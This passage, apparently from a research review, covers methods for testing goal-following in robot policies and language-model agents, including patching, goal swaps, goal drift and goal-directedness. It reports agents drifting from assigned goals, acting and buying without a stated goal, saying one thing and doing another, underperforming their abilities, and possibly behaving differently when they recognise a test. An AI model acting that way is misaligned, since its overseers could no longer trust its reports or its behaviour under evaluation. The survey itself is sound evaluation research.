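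Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer could also redirect the mouse, although this didn't work for every part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also guide the mouse toward it.

A follow-up post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examines a channel near the network's output. In mazes like those used in training, high activity in this channel meant that the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, high activity often meant that the path to the corner led up. Someone who fitted a probe only to the original mazes could easily have labeled the channel "cheese is up", because the cheese and the corner were always close together in those mazes. Setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes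 with the cheese at the bottom right. The channel therefore affected the mouse's route and usually hurt its performance in these mazes.

### Patching robot policies

A robot's output is a movement, so the measure has to include direction. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses

E = (τ_patch − τ_old) · (τ_new − τ_old) / |τ_new − τ_old|²

Here τ_old is the predicted path under the original instruction, τ_new is the path in the same scene under an instruction for another object, and τ_patch is the path after patching. Suppose the gripper would go 10 cm left under the old instruction and 10 cm right under the new one. If a patch sends it 5 cm right, E is (15 × 20) / 20², or 0.75. A patch that only shifted the old path upward would score 0.

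A score of 1 means that the patch had the same effect as changing the instruction, which may not be the right effect. If the instruction doesn't affect the policy's behavior, τ_new and τ_old are the same and E is undefined. Experimenters therefore need to run an ordinary goal swap first, to find scenes where the instruction changes the robot's behavior and to check whether the change is correct.

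The researchers patched the connections that carry information from the layers of each policy's vision-language part to its action part. In MolmoBot, a VLA with 36 such connections, patching one of them gave an E above 0.5, and patching three neighboring ones gave nearly 0.7. In π0.5, patching the best single connection gave more than 0.35, and patching the best three gave more than 0.7. Most other single connections had little effect.

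Retraining supported this result. A version of MolmoBot with only three of the connections succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. With the same amount of further training, a version that kept only the most influential connection succeeded in 44.5%, and one that kept only a connection from an earlier layer succeeded in 17.8%.

The study also separates the choice of object from its location by swapping two objects' positions between runs. Suppose the robot is told to pick up an apple on the left, with a banana on the right, and the patch comes from a run in which it was told to pick up a banana on the left. The robot should go right, to the banana, if the patch carries the object's identity, and keep going left if it carries a location. In the early and middle layers, the activations at the object's name determined which object the robot chose. In later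 layers, the activations at other words, and in π0.5 also at parts of the image, carried the location.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the activations of the robot policy π0.5 during one task and copied them into the part of the network that produces actions at every step of another task in a different scene. The robot reproduced the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In 50 trials on a real arm, they moved the block 10 to 15 cm after the recording, and the gripper still closed at the old position every time, sometimes on nothing. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed places rather than a concept of the task.

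Their patches seem to have carried information about places. But in the simulated test, they replaced the activations at every action position in two layers near the end of the action part. In those layers, the activations may be little more than movement commands, and copying them would reproduce the movement even if earlier layers had chosen the object by name. The experiment therefore can't rule out a representation of the goal earlier in the network.

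### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every layer and position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients. If a_clean and a_corrupt are the activations at some location under the normal and altered instructions, and M is a score for the output, then

exact effect = M(altered run with a_clean patched in) − M(altered run)

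estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇M

The gradient ∇M, computed on the altered run, is the rate at which M changes with each activation. The estimate is accurate only if that rate stays roughly constant between a_corrupt and a_clean. In the earlier one-line function, the gradient was zero at the "cup" code of 2. If "bowl" (code 0) is the normal goal and "cup" is the altered one, the estimated effect is (0 − 2) × 0, or zero, but the exact effect is −1, a complete change of object.

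Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's Long suite. They altered the instructions in five ways:

- replacing words with synonyms
- replacing words with more general terms, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing directions, such as "left" and "right"
- naming objects that weren't in the scene
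- deleting the instruction

By the gradient estimate, reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both policies' action parts, especially layer 1 in π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T it had about the same effect as using a synonym. GR00T's sensitivity to language was mostly in the first third of its 32 layers, while π0.5's was split between early and late layers.

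They then checked selected layers with activation patching. The correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by patching was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. At four of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect of reversing directions was at most 0.0013, while the effects measured by patching were −0.05 or stronger. The map of important layers is therefore credible for GR00T, but for π0.5 only the results from the directly patched layers deserve much weight.

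Even the exact effects don't show whether a policy understood its instruction, because M is the error in predicting the original demonstration. One Long task is to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right one. If the directions are reversed, a robot that obeys them will depart from the demonstration and its error will rise, but the error will also rise if the new words merely disrupt its movements. As Wulff and Cangelosi say, their measure shows that language influences the action, not that the policy interprets the language correctly. The weak response to absent objects may also be partly due to the suite, since most Long scenes reveal the task.

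### Replacing the reasoning text

Some VLAs write a short plan before they move, and experimenters can read and replace this intermediate signal as ordinary text. Trinh and colleagues used DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before each set of ten actions. Their program could replace object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

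In the main test, the policy received an altered instruction with the reasoning it would have written from the correct instruction and the current image. The table shows success on the original task in the Goal suite, with 600 episodes per row.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | object names altered | 76.5% |
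| Altered | written from the altered instruction | 11.5% |
| Altered | correct text injected | 59.3% |

Injecting the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. The Goal scene doesn't reveal the task, and the instruction named the wrong objects, so the reasoning text must have guided the robot.

Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success with the injected text would fall 5 to 15 points short of normal, but it fell 38.0 points short. The altered instruction may still have influenced the actions directly, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted the policy. The injection itself may also have lowered success, because it duplicated the markers around the reasoning text. The researchers checked the injection's effect on only a single action. Injecting the policy's own unaltered reasoning throughout entire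 episodes would measure any such effect.

The second row of the table shows that wrong reasoning hurts performance even when the instruction is correct, but it doesn't show whether the robot pursued the wrong object. The researchers watched five of these episodes, all for the stove task. The robot succeeded in the three where the altered text named something absent, such as a basket. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Most of the replacement names referred to objects that weren't in the scene, so the 20.8-point drop may understate how far reasoning text can redirect the policy. A test that used only replacement goals the robot could carry out, and scored both the original and replacement goals, would show which text the robot follows when its instruction and its reasoning disagree.

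## Testing goals given as text to language-model agents

DeepThinkVLA received its instruction and reasoning as text and its view of the table through a camera. An agent built on a language model often receives all its input as text. The model receives a prompt, writes a command such as a search or a purchase, receives the result and continues. The goal input is one passage in that text, either in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or in a user's message.

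A language-model agent receives its goal as text along with its other input, so it isn't always clear which passage is the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents one goal in the system prompt, then added a user message asking for the opposite. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user. The Gemini agents were still following instructions, but they gave the user's message priority over the system prompt. Experimenters therefore need to decide in advance which passage counts as the goal.

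Language models also have dispositions from training, such as a tendency to be helpful, which can produce default behavior. They can also describe goals that don't match their actions. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a text-based household simulator in which a model holding a phone correctly restated its task of putting two phones in a safe, then put the phone in a drawer. Tests should score what the agent does and measure its statements separately.

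### Two opposite goals and a control

To run a goal swap on a language-model agent, the experimenter keeps the documents, tools and starting state the same and changes only the goal passage. With text, it is easy to change something else by accident. *JANUS* (2026) compares summaries that models write from the same facts with and without a goal. In one example about health insurance, the system prompt with the goal makes the model an enrollment specialist whose program's goal is to get more families to join a plan. The neutral prompt gives it no such role and tells it to use only the provided facts. A difference between the summaries could therefore come from the goal, the role or the instruction to use only the provided facts.

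A condition with no goal shows what the agent does by default. Suppose an agent has to order parts from either a cheap supplier or a low-emission one. The experimenter runs it 100 times with each of two opposite goals and 100 times with none. Each cell below gives the number of runs in which the agent chose the cheap supplier, the low-emission supplier and neither, in that order.

| Agent | Goal: lowest cost | Goal: lowest emissions | No goal |
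|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 / 3 / 2 | 4 / 94 / 2 | 60 / 36 / 4 |
| B | 90 / 8 / 2 | 86 / 11 / 3 | 88 / 9 / 3 |
| C | 96 / 2 / 2 | 55 / 42 / 3 | 93 / 4 / 3 |

With the cost goal alone, all three agents look obedient. The effect of the goal is the difference in cheap orders between the first two conditions, with an approximate 95% margin of

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

This gives 91 ± 6 percentage points for A, 4 ± 9 for B and 41 ± 10 for C. Agent B has a strong default and no clear response to its goal. Compared with its default of 93 cheap orders in the control, C places only 3 more under the cost goal but 38 fewer under the emissions goal, so its apparent obedience to the cost goal is mostly its default behavior. Averaged over the two goals, obedience is 94.5% for A, 50.5% for B and 69% for C.

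Deleting the goal passage may leave a goal implied elsewhere in the prompt. If the prompt still calls the agent a purchasing manager at a struggling company, the agent may infer that it should save money. The control then measures the default behavior under that prompt, not the model's default in general. Results from 100 runs with one wording of a goal may not hold for other wordings, so it is better to write each goal in several ways and divide the runs among them.

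A factorial experiment extends this design by varying several features of the prompt independently. *Propensity Inference* (2026) tests 23 language models on 12 factors, including whether the model receives a goal, whether that goal conflicts with another, whether there is a threat, and how much oversight there is. The goals are drawn at random from eight that Lynch and colleagues used in 2025. The effects of particular goals were more similar within a family of models than between families, but the researchers found them otherwise hard to interpret. A result from one goal and one model may therefore not hold for others.

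### Acting without a usable goal

Liu and colleagues removed the goal partway through a task. They took 400 moments from recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history and current observation unchanged. The prompt let the model ask a question instead of acting, but GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop.

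The agents could often guess the next step from the history. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious, such as opening a closed safe after carrying a phone to it, and in 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. Opening a safe might be reasonable under many goals, but some actions depended on the missing details. In one WebShop run, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal wasn't stated, guessed from its own earlier click that the user wanted gray curtains, and bought them.

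The researchers then swapped the task at 458 recorded moments, choosing new tasks for which the next recorded action would be wrong. They measured how often seven smaller models still took the recorded action as they trained on demonstrations. In ALFWorld, Ministral-8B did so in 14.0% of responses after 20 training updates and 55.0% after 800. The rate rose over this period in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Like the robot demonstrations, these recordings let a model predict many actions from the context alone. The researchers counted unreadable responses as avoiding the recorded action, so the low early rates don't necessarily mean that the models followed the new tasks.

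A corrupted goal can also remain mostly readable. When Liu and colleagues shortened ALFWorld tasks to keywords such as "kettle shelf", GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate over full episodes fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. When they deleted details from ScienceWorld tasks, such as which box to use for which result, its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, even though it could ask for the missing information. It asked no questions in 59 of the 62 episodes where it failed with the corrupted task but succeeded with the full one.

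### Goal drift

An agent may follow its goal at first but later depart from it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a stock-trading simulation. A language model managed the portfolio of a fictional fund, with a system prompt instructing it either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited one goal or the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no direct instruction to change goals.

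The researchers compared each run with one that had the same goal but no pressure:

drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure

Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero, so random variation alone can make average drift slightly positive.

Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Since they drifted in both directions, a fixed preference for one goal can't explain all of the drift. They could have drifted more from the profit goal because of their dispositions or because the messages against it were more persuasive. Runs with the same messages and no goal would help separate these explanations. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026)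 also finds that drift in coding agents depends on direction, and identifies the models' values, pressure and accumulated context as likely factors.

Drift fell significantly for every model and goal when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal. Some of the earlier drift may therefore have been a reasonable interpretation of the instructions, since a fund manager told to maximize profits might still consider contaminated groundwater. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no general criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation.

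In another test, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to minimizing emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after as few as 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in any of 240 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks, but scoring its sales as well showed that the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its high-emission stocks it failed to sell.

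The old context could cause drift through its length or its content. To separate these, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the text the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length alone explains little of it. They also replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replacements. They took this as a sign that agents copy patterns from their context. But an agent that copies random strings can't trade, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing either goal, which weakens this evidence.

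### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the pressure test with models from 2025, using an explicit profit goal. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

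Several other models identified the correct goal but didn't fully carry it out, which may be partly due to the prompt's wording. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the profit goal perfectly when the prompt didn't say that the agent had to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held, but did so consistently when the same goal came with that requirement. Inherited drift was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to sort a queue of patients, so the stock-trading results don't give a general rate of drift for these models.

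### Changing the goal partway through

After its goal changes, a language-model agent usually still has a transcript of everything it did under the old goal, whereas a robot policy without memory has no trace of its old instruction. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions and ran them for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched reliably when it reasoned before acting, but the standard version consistently failed to switch, as did Qwen3-235B.

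This test is hard on the agents because no message announced the change and they were under pressure to pursue profit in the second phase. Two controls would show how much the earlier conversation matters. One would start agents with the emissions goal and the same portfolio, but without that conversation. The other would keep the conversation and announce the new goal in a message.

Announced changes are the subject of *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which uses 165 web tasks such as shopping and finding routes. The agent starts with an altered request, and a message restores the intended one about 60% of the way through. The message adds a missing detail, revises a wrong one or retracts an unnecessary one. Control runs never receive the message, but the researchers score them on the same final request. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

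| Type of change | Successes without the message | Successes with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22 of 165 | 91 of 165 |
| Revision | 4 of 165 | 89 of 165 |
| Retraction | 50 of 165 | 85 of 165 |

In the control for revisions, the agent rarely met the final request by accident, so the new text caused nearly all the successes. For retractions, the success rate with the message overstates its effect, because the agent often succeeded without it. In the 76 failures after a revision, the agent may have redirected its work badly, or the tasks may have been too hard. Runs with the final request given from the start would help distinguish these explanations.

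Late changes hurt the robots' performance but not Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 succeeded 47.3% of the time when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57.0% of the time when it came four fifths of the way through. The messages corrected details of the task instead of replacing it, so much of the earlier work probably remained useful.

An agent's earlier actions can also preserve the old goal outside the transcript. In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. Clearing the conversation wouldn't have fixed this, because the old starting point was still on the web page.

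*AgentChangeBench* (2025) separately counts the turns until an agent acknowledges a new goal, uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal. An agent that acknowledges the change at once but keeps using tools for the old task would score well only on the first count. *SWE-Shift* (2026) includes authorized goal changes in coding tasks and requires that the agent can still complete the task afterward.

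*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether failed agents are still doing the old task, using a "staleness" score for failures that fit the old goal. On WebShop, staleness ranged from 4.4% to 9.7% across agents that asked questions in different ways, while success after a change ranged from 41% to 53%. Most failures therefore weren't simple continuations of the old task. But the simulated users didn't fully announce their changes, so some stale answers came from agents that had never received the new goal in full.

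### Performance relative to ability

A low score can mean that an agent lacks the skill for a goal or that it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing performance with what the model's measured abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

An agent's goal-directedness is (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀), where R is its average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the predicted result if the agent used its abilities fully. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the agent is predicted to reach 17 cm if it fully uses its ability to measure, and its towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

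To predict R_c, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, which it could repeat as often as it liked. The researchers then simulated an agent that makes estimation errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. All the models took fewer measurements per block in the full task than when they only had to estimate height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not.

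Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell short of full goal-directedness. These phrases change the tone but not the goal, so a comparison of two goals should use equally forceful wording for both.

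The method assumes that models use their full ability on the small tasks. If a model underperforms on them too, R_c will be too low and the model's goal-directedness will look too high. The score also doesn't show that the goal text caused the behavior. A model that built tall towers by default could score 1 with the goal deleted, so experimenters still need to swap or remove the goal to test whether it controls the behavior.

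### Discarded runs and recognized tests

Randomly assigning goals makes a comparison fair only if the experimenter counts every run. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analyzes a coding agent that creates modified versions of itself, sometimes with a randomly assigned goal such as submitting fewer empty solutions. Among the new versions that worked and completed enough test tasks, those made with this goal reduced empty solutions by an average of 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for those made with other aims. But many attempts produced no usable version, and the goal can affect which attempts do. Across all attempts, those with the goal were 10 percentage points more likely to produce a working version that submitted fewer empty solutions, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21).

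The same problem arises when a model recognizes that it is in a test. Menon and colleagues saw explicit signs of this in some transcripts, and suggest that a model might follow the latest instruction in order to show that it is flexible. If recognition affects every condition equally, the difference in behavior between goals may still be informative, but the obedience rates may not apply to ordinary use. An unrealistic goal can make recognition more likely in one condition. For example, few employers would tell a fund manager to ignore emissions completely.

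Experimenters can search transcripts for remarks about being tested and report how often they appear under each goal. They shouldn't just discard the runs with these remarks, because the goal may have influenced which runs contain them. Making the materials more realistic and rerunning every condition is safer, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.
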